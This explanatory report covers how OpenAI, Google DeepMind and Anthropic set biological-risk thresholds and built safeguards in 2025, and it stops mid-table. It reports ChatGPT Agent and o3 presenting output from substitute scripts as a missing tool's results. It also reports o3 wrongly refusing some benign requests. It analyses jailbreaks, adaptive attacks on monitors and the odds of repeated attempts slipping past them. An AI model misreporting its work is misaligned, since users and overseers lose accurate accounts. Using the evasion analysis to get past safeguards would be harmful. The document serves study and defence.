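# Biological misuse safeguards at OpenAI and Google DeepMind for 2025 frontier models

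## Capability thresholds and the layers of protection around a model

Biological misuse safeguards are the measures that developers of large language models use to prevent people from getting help with biological weapons from those models. They range from training a model to refuse certain requests to checking users' identities. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, still held that even its most advanced models could not pose severe biological risks without safeguards. Two months later, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level. Over the rest of the year, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released models that they judged close to being able to help people make biological weapons, or possibly past that point. Anthropic, which makes the Claude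 models, had reached a similar judgement about one of its own models in May.

All three companies had written down beforehand where that point lay and what they would do when they reached it. Their policies share a vocabulary, most of which is based on the idea of uplift.

### Uplift, and why novices matter

Uplift is how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what they could do with other resources, such as a search engine. A model that recites a textbook page to someone who owns the textbook gives no uplift, even if the page is alarming.

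The size of the uplift therefore depends on the comparison, and the companies chose different ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) compares a person who has the model with a person who uses no generative AI. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) uses the tools that attackers would have had in 2023. An early, fixed baseline helps because, if developers compared each model only with the one before it, many small gains could add up to a dangerous capability without any single release appearing to provide uplift.

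In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, counts specialized knowledge, troubleshooting guidance and procedural instruction as relevant help when they meaningfully reduce the expertise, resources or time a low-skill actor would need. The Forum says developers are converging on this "non-expert uplift" threshold.

Few people have the training to make a biological weapon, and few of those want to. The main concern with novices is that a model could supply the training they lack and so increase the number of people able to make one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) adds that there is no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. The concern with experts is that a model could help them make attacks more severe. OpenAI links novice uplift to more frequent attacks with known agents, and reserves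 a higher level, Critical, for a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could carry out the whole production cycle without human intervention. Anthropic also has a higher threshold for models that would substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

OpenAI uses "novice" to mean anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

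### The three thresholds of 2025

OpenAI's biological threshold is called High and comes from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. Google DeepMind's is "CBRN uplift 1" (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). It is one of the company's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels at which Google says a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. The wording below is from version 2.0, released in February 2025. Anthropic's threshold is CBRN-3, in the policy that took effect on 14 May 2025. Reaching it triggers AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of deployment and security standards.

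The table uses two more terms. Dual-use knowledge is useful for legitimate research but could also help someone make a weapon. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

| | OpenAI: High | Google DeepMind: CBRN uplift 1 | Anthropic: CBRN-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help that counts | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | ability to "significantly assist" with "dual-use scientific protocols" | ability to "significantly help" |
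| Recipient | "novice" actors | "a low-resourced actor" | people "with basic technical backgrounds" |
| Result | they can create "known biological or chemical threats" | "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" | they "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons" |
| Duty before release | misuse safeguards that meet the High standard | a safety case that a governance body finds adequate | the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, and a check that ASL-4 is unnecessary |
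| Duty to protect the weights | security controls that meet the High standard | security roughly at Level 2 on a scale from RAND, a research organization | the ASL-3 Security Standard, aimed at thieves other than states |

These definitions overlap but are not identical. OpenAI's covers creating a threat, while Anthropic's covers creating and deploying one. On a literal reading, a model that helped only with creation could be High at OpenAI but below CBRN-3 at Anthropic. Anthropic's safeguards report restates the threshold as "obtaining, producing, or deploying", which would remove this difference. Google's definition refers to resources, while the other two refer to training, so a virologist with no money would be low-resourced but not a novice. OpenAI's category also covers chemical weapons, but the company uses biological tests as the indicator for both because biological threats could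 be more severe.

These texts have since changed. Google reworded its level in September 2025 and assessed Gemini 3 Pro against the new wording, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on a later revision, describes a new tier of levels below the CCLs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

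When an OpenAI model reaches the High threshold, staff compile a Safeguards Report that matches each plausible route to severe harm with the protections against it. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether those protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board itself can reverse it. For "general availability", which excludes releases with significant restrictions on users, Google DeepMind requires a safety case, an assessable argument that the company has reduced the severe risks to an appropriate level. Anthropic must show that its deployment safeguards are robust to persistent attempts at misuse.

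OpenAI and Google both left open the option of doing less if competitors did less. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

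*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on version 2, objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for misuse safeguards. The objection is fair, because OpenAI lists possible safeguards and ways of testing them but labels the list illustrative and doesn't specify what results would be good enough. Anthropic concedes much the same about its own standard. Nobody can ground the probability of an AI-assisted attack in real-world statistics, so Anthropic interprets its standard qualitatively, as a requirement to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them.

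### Crossed, not ruled out, or treated as crossed

It can be unclear whether a model has reached a threshold, and the companies handle this uncertainty differently. In a hypothetical case, a developer sets its threshold at the point where novices with the model complete a laboratory exercise twice as often as novices without it. If a trial puts the ratio between 2.3 and 3.5, the developer can conclude that the model has reached the threshold. If the range is 0.9 to 1.4, the developer can rule that out. A range of 1.2 to 2.8 is inconclusive because it includes values on both sides of the threshold, so the developer needs a rule for what to do next.

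OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds" fixed in advance, and can add what it calls deep dives, such as probing by experts or laboratory studies. The Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and either judges whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or asks for more research. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), the safety document published alongside those models, reports that neither reached the High threshold. They were the first models released under version 2 of the framework. The framework has no category for models whose status remains uncertain, but OpenAI commits to start building safeguards once a model appears likely to cross the threshold, before any formal finding.

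Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its CCLs. A test result at an alert threshold indicates that a model may reach the CCL before the next round of tests. The company then assesses how close the model is to the CCL, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan, which can include holding back deployment if the available mitigations are inadequate. If the assessment is inconclusive, the company labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies mitigations accordingly. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind explains that this judgement includes a safety margin for the limits of the tests and of the threat modelling. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold, and the company could not at first rule out that the model was at the CCL, but later analysis led the company to conclude that the model had not reached the CCL.

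Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, and if it cannot, it will "act as though the model has surpassed" it. This rule led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3, and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) documents that release. In the announcement, Anthropic said its policy permitted a higher standard "than we are sure is needed", and that it could remove the protections if further tests showed that the model had not passed the threshold. ASL-3 safeguards therefore do not prove that a model could help a novice build a weapon, since Anthropic may have applied them only because it could not show that the model was unable to.

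### Why developers test a model that does not refuse

Capability tests would mislead if developers ran them on the product that customers use. That product refuses many questions about dangerous biology, so a low score could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it refused to answer. If an attacker got past the refusals, only the lack of knowledge would still offer protection.

Developers therefore test a helpful-only model, a version trained without refusals. OpenAI requires the tested version to have a negligible rate of safety refusals on the relevant tests and to run at the most capable settings with the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in several steps). The company still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people keep finding ways to improve a model's performance after release.

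OpenAI had previously also used capability tests to check safeguards, rerunning them on the protected model and looking for a lower score. Version 2 calls that approach flawed and replaces it with separate assessments of each safeguard. The flaw is that a plain test question shows only that the model refuses when asked plainly, and an attacker would try other approaches. A helpful-only model is still useful as a baseline when testing safeguards. Anthropic compared the answers from such a model with those that testers had extracted from a protected system, to see how much useful detail remained.

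### One harmless question and one forbidden request

One user might ask how a vaccine helps the immune system recognize a virus, while another might ask for laboratory instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. Both requests go to the same model, with the same protections.

Refusal training changes the model itself, teaching it to answer the vaccine question and decline the request for instructions. OpenAI also lists filtering dangerous material out of the training data as an option, which would leave the model with less to withhold. A trained model may still refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. On its standard test, which covers many subjects besides biology, OpenAI scored o3 at 0.84 for complying with benign requests, where 1 would mean that it never wrongly refused one. The model may also comply with a forbidden request if the user has found a jailbreak, a prompt designed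 to get around refusals.

Separate models screen the conversation. They have to distinguish ordinary biology from the dangerous part, because a filter that looked only at subject matter would also flag the vaccine question. OpenAI did this in ChatGPT Agent with a two-stage monitor, and Anthropic did it with filters called constitutional classifiers. The vaccine answer goes through, but for the forbidden request, the filter can block either the user's message or the model's reply. Screening the reply gives the filter a second chance if the message did not look suspicious. Anthropic also runs stronger classifiers on past conversations. These can use more time and computing power because no user is waiting, but they can only discover a leak after it has happened.

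Account-level enforcement considers a user's behavior across conversations, which can help distinguish a student who strays once into a forbidden subject from someone who rephrases the same request for a week. Someone who asks about vaccines should never notice it. OpenAI describes automated detection with escalation to human reviewers, who can ban users or organizations, and also describes channels to law enforcement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), in its September version, lists account moderation and user verification among possible measures.

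Vetted access exists because some legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers, may need the dual-use details that the filters block. Anthropic lets some customers use its models without the real-time classifiers after staff manually review the organization's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security. Attackers could abuse any such exemption, a threat that Anthropic considered but judges unlikely.

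None of the outer layers would protect against misuse if someone stole the model's weights. The thief could run the model without the filter or account system and could train away the refusals, which is why all three policies pair deployment safeguards with security.

If refusal training and the filter each let through one forbidden request in ten, and they failed independently, one request in a hundred would get past both. But a technique that defeats one may also help against the other, so the actual share could be higher. Developers therefore rely on red teaming, in which people try to make the whole system produce what it should withhold.

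Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single techniques that defeat safeguards across many different harmful requests. Anthropic adds that the worst ones leave the model's answers as detailed and correct as before, and that jailbreaks vary both in how many requests they work on and in how well they preserve the quality of answers. Its concern rests on the assumption that a novice would put dozens of queries to the model over weeks or months, and so would gain little from a jailbreak that worked once. Anthropic acknowledges that this assumption may be wrong, since a novice might get a good plan in one short session and carry it out alone. It provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis but maintains that its safeguards reduce that risk too.

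### Measuring a filter

Three figures recur in the companies' accounts of their filters. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1 combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean. In an invented sample of 10,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful, a filter might perform like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
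| Flagged | 90 | 210 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,690 |

Recall = true alarms / all harmful items = 90 / (90 + 10) = 0.90

Precision = true alarms / all alarms = 90 / (90 + 210) = 0.30

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.30 × 0.90 / 1.20 = 0.45

The filter misses one in ten harmful conversations, and seven in ten of its alarms are false. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Sending 210 harmless conversations to a second, more careful check would be a minor problem, but banning 210 innocent users would be a serious failure. F1 doesn't account for these consequences because it weights precision and recall equally. A filter with the two figures swapped would also score 0.45, but it would miss 70 of the 100 harmful conversations.

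Precision also depends on how rare misuse is. If only 10 of the 10,000 conversations were harmful and the filter made errors at the same rates, it would catch 9 of them and raise about 212 false alarms, so precision would fall from 30 percent to about 4 percent. Recall would stay at 90 percent for requests like those in the sample, but it could be much lower against people deliberately trying to get past the filter.

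## OpenAI o3 and o4-mini: a reasoning monitor below the High threshold

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and both can browse the web and run code. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group placed both models below the High threshold, so the Preparedness Framework did not call for a Safeguards Report. OpenAI still deployed them with a new monitor that could block answers posing biological or chemical risks.

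That fits OpenAI's commitment to start work on safeguards before any formal finding. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the day before the launch, that safety would increasingly depend on having the right safeguards in the real world. But without a Safeguards Report, OpenAI did not have to show that the monitor reduced the risk to any particular level, and its account of the monitor is only two short paragraphs long.

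### The warning from February

In the o3 system card, published in April, OpenAI warned that several biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". It expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". OpenAI took this passage almost word for word, with a note of its origin, from its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated seven weeks earlier, on 25 February. Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web in many steps and writes a report on what it finds, and it ran on an early version of o3.

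OpenAI assessed deep research under the first version of its framework, which had four risk levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical). The Safety Advisory Group rated it Medium, the highest level at which the company could release a model, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI reached the same finding about o3 and o4-mini in April, but version 2 of the framework had dropped Low and Medium, so the result was "not High". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an online commentary, argues that the two discarded levels were useful for thinking about how capable a model is. That seems right in this case, since "not High" covers everything from a model that knows no biology to one just below the High threshold.

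OpenAI did not specify which tests it meant by "several". They may have included BioLP-Bench, a published set of 800 questions about 11 laboratory protocols, on which OpenAI found that o3-mini and all later models beat the expert baseline of 38.4 percent. The experts who tried deep research were less alarmed. Specialists from Signature Science probed a version without the final safety training for ideas about new biological threats, and an analysis of 31 scenarios found none that reached a high or critical level. Other experts, who had seen the test results and used the model a little, thought it would not fully enable the average novice to create a biological threat. This doesn't contradict the warning, because the threshold requires meaningful help to a novice, not full enablement.

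### Four tests of biological knowledge

OpenAI's assessment of o3 and o4-mini drew on four biology tests that it had also run on deep research. In the table, the two February figures in the ProtocolQA and tacit knowledge rows are for deep research with and without web browsing.

| Test | Format | Human baseline | o3 and o4-mini, April | Deep research, February |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-form biorisk questions | written answers | none given | helpful-only versions above 20% at every stage | above 20% at every stage without safety training |
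| Virology troubleshooting | 350 multiple-choice questions | 40% (average) | all versions above 40% | 55%, or 62% without safety training |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 short-answer questions | 54% (consensus), 42% (median) | all below 54%; all but one below 42% | 28% and 27% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | multiple-choice questions | 80% (consensus), 63% (80th-percentile expert) | above 63%, none above 80% | 68% and 72% |

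The long-form questions cover five stages of creating a biological threat, which OpenAI calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a firm that had worked with dangerous biological agents in national security settings. A version of o1-preview, an older model, graded the answers against detailed rubrics, and OpenAI checked its grading with a biosecurity expert. The versions of o3 and o4-mini intended for customers consistently refused every question about operational planning. OpenAI concluded that the helpful-only versions seemed able to combine relevant information at all five stages. It also warned that the test was nearing saturation, where scores are too high to distinguish between models.

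SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, supplied the virology questions, which combine text with images and ask what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. OpenAI kept the questions out of its models' training data. OpenAI reports an average human score of 40 percent but does not describe the people who took the test. Even GPT-4o, a much weaker model, beat that average, so the baseline is little help in deciding which models are dangerous.

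ProtocolQA began as a multiple-choice test from FutureHouse, a research organization. Each question introduces a serious error into a published laboratory protocol, describes the result and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI removed the answer options, which made the test harder and more realistic, and gave it to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their consensus score (apparently for their pooled answers) was 54 percent, and their median score was 42 percent. The helpful-only o3 with web access was the only version of o3 or o4-mini that reached the scientists' median. Deep research had scored at most 28 percent in February, so the best result rose by at least 14 percentage points in seven weeks.

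Some of that gain could reflect leaked answers, since ProtocolQA was already public and OpenAI acknowledges that the models may have benefited from online discussion of it. The set is also small, with only 108 questions. If these were a random draw from a larger pool, a score of 42 percent would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. OpenAI's confidence intervals mostly leave out this sampling uncertainty, because they reflect how much a model's answers vary across repeated attempts at the same questions.

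The tacit knowledge test, another collaboration with Gryphon Scientific, covers things that people in a field know but rarely write down. Some answers are known only to people who have tried the protocol, and an outsider could get others only by tracking down whoever wrote a particular paper. The questions were unpublished, so the models could not find the answers online, but browsing still raised the score of the release version of o3 by 7 percent. Every o3 and o4-mini version in OpenAI's comparison beat the 80th-percentile expert but not the experts' consensus.

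Compared with people, the models did better on the multiple-choice tests than on ProtocolQA, which required written answers. ProtocolQA is probably the better guide to practical help, because someone whose experiment has failed doesn't have a list of possible explanations to choose from. Almost every version did worse than the median scientist on ProtocolQA.

### From scores to a verdict

None of the four tests measures uplift. Measuring it directly would require comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't. OpenAI instead compared models with people, mostly experts. A model that scores below the median PhD scientist could still greatly help someone who would have scored close to zero.

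The Safety Advisory Group therefore had to use judgement to reach a verdict from the scores. OpenAI does not say what scores would have pointed to High, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework does not discuss the capability tests in detail. OpenAI explains briefly that the models can help experts with operational planning, but that the added risk is limited because such experts already know a great deal. The company treats this ability as a possible early sign of what later models will do.

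OpenAI also gave two government institutes early access to the models. The US AI Safety Institute could test biological capabilities, and the UK AI Security Institute could test chemical and biological capabilities and received an early version of the safeguards. OpenAI summarized the work of three other outside evaluators, on autonomy, deception and cybersecurity, but published no findings from either institute in the o3 card, so the card's evidence on biology is OpenAI's own.

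### What is known about the monitor

OpenAI describes a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" for biological and chemical risk that can block the model's responses. It says the monitor is similar to the one it used for GPT-4o image generation, which it had launched three weeks earlier.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the image system in more detail. When a user asks for a picture, the chat model can refuse. If it doesn't, classifiers check the prompt and can block the request before the system makes an image. The reasoning monitor and classifiers for child sexual abuse material then check the finished image and can stop it from reaching the user. The monitor is a reasoning model that OpenAI trained specifically to apply its content policies, and it can interpret both text and images.

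It isn't clear how much of this design carried over to biology. OpenAI does not say whether the biology monitor reads the user's message, the model's private reasoning or only the answer. It also doesn't say whether the monitor checks every conversation, or whether it covers outside developers' products as well as ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, OpenAI's later account of its image safeguards, describes a reasoning monitor that checks both the images a user supplies and those the system produces. OpenAI described its biology monitor more fully when it released ChatGPT Agent.

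Some of this secrecy may be deliberate. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), OpenAI said it withholds details that could help people get around its safeguards. That is a good reason to keep the monitor's exact policy private, but a weaker reason to omit how often the monitor blocks harmless questions.

Besides the monitor, OpenAI filtered harmful material out of the training data and trained the models to refuse high-risk biological requests while still answering benign ones. It was also developing classifiers to identify dangerous biological prompts more accurately, so that it could act against the accounts behind them.

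### Where the 98.7 percent comes from

OpenAI tested the monitor on conversations from a red-teaming campaign on biological risk. The red teamers worked for about 1,000 hours and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI simulated how the monitor would have handled those conversations and found that it would have missed four.

Recall = (309 − 4) / 309 = 305 / 309 = 0.987

Four misses are few, so chance could have shifted the result noticeably. A Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty for a proportion close to 0 or 1. With n = 309 conversations, an observed recall of p = 0.987 and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence:

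Interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n) = 0.967 to 0.995

The data are consistent with a monitor that misses between about one in 200 and one in 30 unsafe conversations. The calculation assumes that the conversations were independent, which they probably were not. A red teamer who finds an approach that works is likely to reuse it, and the monitor will tend to catch or miss the resulting conversations together. If the 309 conversations provided only as much information as 100 independent ones, the interval would widen to between 94.1 and 99.7 percent.

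OpenAI does not describe the four misses, so it is unclear whether they had a common cause. One technique that worked four times would be more worrying than four unrelated mistakes, because an attacker might be able to reuse it.

Some press accounts gave the figure a much broader meaning. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models*, described it as the rate at which the models declined risky prompts, and CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reported that the system had blocked 98.7 percent of risky prompts. But the figure does not measure the models' refusals, and the monitor blocked nothing during the test, because OpenAI applied its blocking rules to the conversations afterwards. The percentage also refers to conversations that red teamers had judged unsafe, not to a sample of ordinary users' requests. OpenAI calls the set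 "challenging", so the monitor might do better against people who make less effort to disguise their requests.

The figure also doesn't measure false alarms. Every conversation in the set was unsafe, so a monitor that blocked all conversations would have scored 100 percent.

OpenAI's image tests show why this matters. For GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI reported both how often the system avoided producing disallowed images and how often it complied with acceptable requests. On prompts from outside red teamers, the prompt and output filters scored 0.955 on the first measure and 0.941 on the second. Adding the chat model's own refusals raised the first score to 0.971 but lowered the second to 0.856. In OpenAI's comparison of chat models, the first score rose from 0.96 with GPT-4o to 0.98 with o3, while the second fell from 0.86 to 0.55. Anyone who saw only the first score would have thought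 the system had improved. For the biology monitor, OpenAI published only the equivalent of that score.

### Attackers who try again

OpenAI notes that the simulation left out adaptive attacks, in which someone tries a new strategy after the monitor blocks them. The red teamers were not responding to the monitor's blocks, so the simulation measured how well the monitor recognizes attempts made without that feedback. A real attacker would notice that no answer had appeared and could change course.

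A simple calculation gives an idea of how much persistence could matter. Suppose that each attempt would produce a dangerous answer if the monitor let it through, and that the monitor misses 4 in 309 such attempts, independently of one another. The chance of at least one miss in k attempts is then:

P = 1 − (305/309)^k

The chance reaches about 50 percent after 53 attempts. An attacker might need fewer by learning from each block, but would never get that far if OpenAI closed the account after the fifth. The protection therefore depends heavily on how quickly someone notices repeated blocks. OpenAI relies on additional human monitoring for this, but the o3 card contains no figures on how many blocked conversations people review or how soon they act.

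In June, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, as saying that 99 percent would not be sufficient and that detection needed to be close to perfect. He added that human monitoring had to catch whatever the automated systems missed, quickly enough to prevent harm. The April result falls short of this much stricter goal, although OpenAI never claimed it was sufficient for a model at the High level.

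## ChatGPT Agent: the first High designation and the two-stage monitor

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025 and treated it as High in biology and chemistry, the first time it had done so for any product. The designation required OpenAI to produce a Safeguards Report, which it had not needed for o3 three months earlier. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an online commentary from the following week, describes OpenAI's safeguards as "load-bearing" for the first time, because the company now argued that they made the system safe, and not just that the model lacked dangerous capabilities.

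An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task. ChatGPT Agent belongs to the same family as o3 and combines deep research with Operator, an earlier OpenAI product that used websites by clicking and typing. According to *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), it uses a virtual computer with a web browser and a terminal for running code, and users can also connect their email and files. Only paying customers could use it at launch.

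### A precaution without proof

In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It called the High designation precautionary. Its previous models were already on the cusp of High, and Agent was a little better. OpenAI believed that recent gains that might each look minor could together take a model over the threshold.

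This reasoning fits OpenAI's use of a fixed 2021 baseline, since a small gap between Agent and o3 doesn't show that Agent is below the threshold. But the argument also depends on how close o3 already was to the threshold, and OpenAI had never published an estimate of that. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* objects that o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and that OpenAI never explained why this would not amount to meaningful uplift. The objection is a good one, because an argument from accumulated small steps cannot show which step crossed the threshold, and OpenAI could have used the same argument for o3.

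Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the company's decision to act before it had proof. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that a release without comprehensive mitigations would have been "deeply irresponsible". Barak argued that materials are less of a barrier to biological weapons than to nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skills. He thought an unprotected Agent could narrow the knowledge gap by giving advice closer to an expert's, but did not claim that it could supply the laboratory skills.

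Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework does not require the company to assume the worst when it is unsure, so the decision about Agent rested on the judgement of the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leaders.

### Better at searching, otherwise close to o3

Agent scored about the same as earlier models on the four biology tests that OpenAI had used for o3. It did no better on virology troubleshooting, and on the tacit knowledge test it again scored between the 80th-percentile expert and the experts' consensus. It had the best score of the models compared on ProtocolQA but remained below the median scientist's 42 percent. OpenAI had reported in April that o3's best result on ProtocolQA was 43 percent, but it lowered that figure to below the median scientist's score after further work to remove answers that the model might have found online.

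Signature Science again tested whether the model could help with new biological threats and rated none of the conversations Critical. Its experts found that the model could synthesize published literature well but gave no significant uplift in designing novel, feasible and dangerous threats.

SecureBio found the clearest gain, on tasks that benefit from retrieving and analyzing many sources. Eight members of its AI group tried a helpful-only version and found it roughly level with o3 on other tasks. For several tests, they picked hard questions that o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten runs and added control questions that o3 reliably got right. On virology, Agent answered the controls correctly and failed the hard questions, as o3 had. It scored below o3 on two unpublished tests, but the product seemed to have changed during testing. It had begun to answer after a single step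 of about 15 seconds instead of searching at length, so those scores are weak evidence about the agent OpenAI meant to release.

World-Class Biology, a very difficult SecureBio test, produced a different result. The group chose ten questions that call for a thorough literature search, for instance because the answer appears in only one publication. Agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. Ten questions are very few. If Agent had been no better than o3, with a 15 percent chance of success on each question, it would still sometimes have scored this well:

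P(4 or more of 10) = 1 − Σ C(10, k) × 0.15^k × 0.85^(10 − k), for k = 0 to 3, = 0.05

So luck alone would produce such a result about one time in 20. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 typically got wrong, which biases the comparison against o3. The result is suggestive and agrees with the group's other impressions. Two SecureBio virologists who spent about ten hours with Agent found that it gave more accurate citations than earlier models, including for obscure publications, and could handle multi-part requests in one interaction.

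Agent was less dependable when it had to operate software. It completed one of SecureBio's computer-based design tasks in nearly every run, but it could not install the specialist tool that another task required. Instead, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results. o3 had done the same after similar failures.

OpenAI separately asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of Agent and fill out a survey. They rated its success at an average of about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. It came close to a subject matter expert on knowledge questions but did worse on tasks that required it to act, partly because of incomplete answers and technical glitches. The experts saw substantial potential for uplift, especially for graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience.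 They thought Agent could compress days of research into minutes.

The experts were more cautious about beginners. They thought an undergraduate with some knowledge of biology would still need practical skills and critical judgement, and that the real threat was a resourceful, persistent novice. The model also gave incorrect details that could set back even semi-experienced people by months and cost them thousands of dollars. The undergraduate they described is close to OpenAI's definition of a novice, so the experts' strongest findings concern people with more experience than the High threshold describes. Their ratings were also based on impressions of uplift rather than measurements.

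*OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, a Transformer newsletter article from the week of the launch, concluded from this evidence that AI systems might be reaching the point where they pose a serious biological risk without safeguards. It added that the public was relying on the companies' "good graces" for those safeguards. OpenAI's framework required it to act once it had made the designation, but nobody outside the company could have forced it to make the designation on such mixed evidence.

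### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

OpenAI had described its plan for High models a month earlier, in its June post on biology. It said it was not acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. It planned to combine training, constant monitoring, human review and adversarial testing, and was already running early versions of the full system on o3. That trial had helped OpenAI improve the automated systems and fix problems in its human review procedures.

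To decide what the safeguards had to stop, OpenAI and outside specialists built a threat model, an account of who might misuse the system and how. The aim was to prevent what the Preparedness Framework calls severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The threat model has two main pathways:

- Novices use the model to acquire or create known biological threats, and to deploy them.
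- Experts use the model to create, modify and deploy known biological threats.

The novice pathway corresponds to the High threshold, although it also covers deployment, which the threshold does not mention. The expert pathway goes beyond the threshold. Outside specialists had identified it as a further concern, and OpenAI decided to guard against it before launch. Neither pathway includes inventing new threats, which belongs to the Critical level.

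OpenAI then broke the work of making a weapon into phases and catalogued dozens of tactics and techniques that an attacker might use. It looked for critical steps, which meet three conditions: failure would greatly slow attackers or make them give up, different kinds of attackers share the step, and AI would be central to completing it. Semi-critical steps are common and benefit from AI, but some attackers could do without them.

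Critical steps are good places to concentrate defences because an attacker has to get through all of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a project has five critical steps and the attacker has an even chance of extracting useful help with each. If the chances are independent, the attacker gets help with all five only once in 32 attempts:

P = 0.5^5 = 1/32 ≈ 0.03

A universal jailbreak would undo this advantage, because a technique that worked at one step would probably work at the others. OpenAI therefore made universal jailbreaks the main focus of its safeguards.

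Like Anthropic, OpenAI assumed that an attacker would have to probe the model for weeks or months. Much of the case for the safeguards depends on this assumption, because such a long effort would give the company time to notice suspicious behavior and close the account before harm occurs. OpenAI acknowledges that its analysis is sensitive to assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort, and says it will revisit them if, for example, international tensions rise or laboratory services become easier to hire.

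OpenAI describes its approach as focused on preventing dangerous answers, with detection of long-term misuse patterns as a further line of defence. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran infers instead that OpenAI chose to detect these patterns rather than try to block every dangerous question. Teran is a consultant to the biosecurity programme of NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

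OpenAI sums up its case in three claims. With the safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". If a harmful answer gets through, OpenAI will detect it and respond before the misuse leads to severe harm. Security controls make it less likely that someone will steal a helpful-only version of the model.

The first claim is too strong given OpenAI's own discussion of the remaining risk, where the company accepts that someone might discover a universal jailbreak after launch. OpenAI considers this risk small enough because such jailbreaks will be hard to find, users who try may lose their accounts, and the company expects to learn of publicly discovered ones and fix them. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* identifies the assumption that users can't jailbreak the system persistently as the weakest part of the case. It also criticizes OpenAI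 for never stating clearly whether its security meets the High standard, which the framework requires. OpenAI lists the kinds of controls it uses to protect the model's weights, such as access restrictions and monitoring, but publishes too little about them for an outsider to judge.

### Three categories of biological content

OpenAI used the threat model to develop a taxonomy that sorts biological content by the danger it poses, and published the taxonomy's three most important categories. The table's training column combines OpenAI's stated rules with what they imply for harmless explanations. The last column follows from the monitor's task of separating weaponization and uplifting dual-use content from the rest of biology.

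| Category | Content | What OpenAI trains the model to do | What the monitor should do with such an answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
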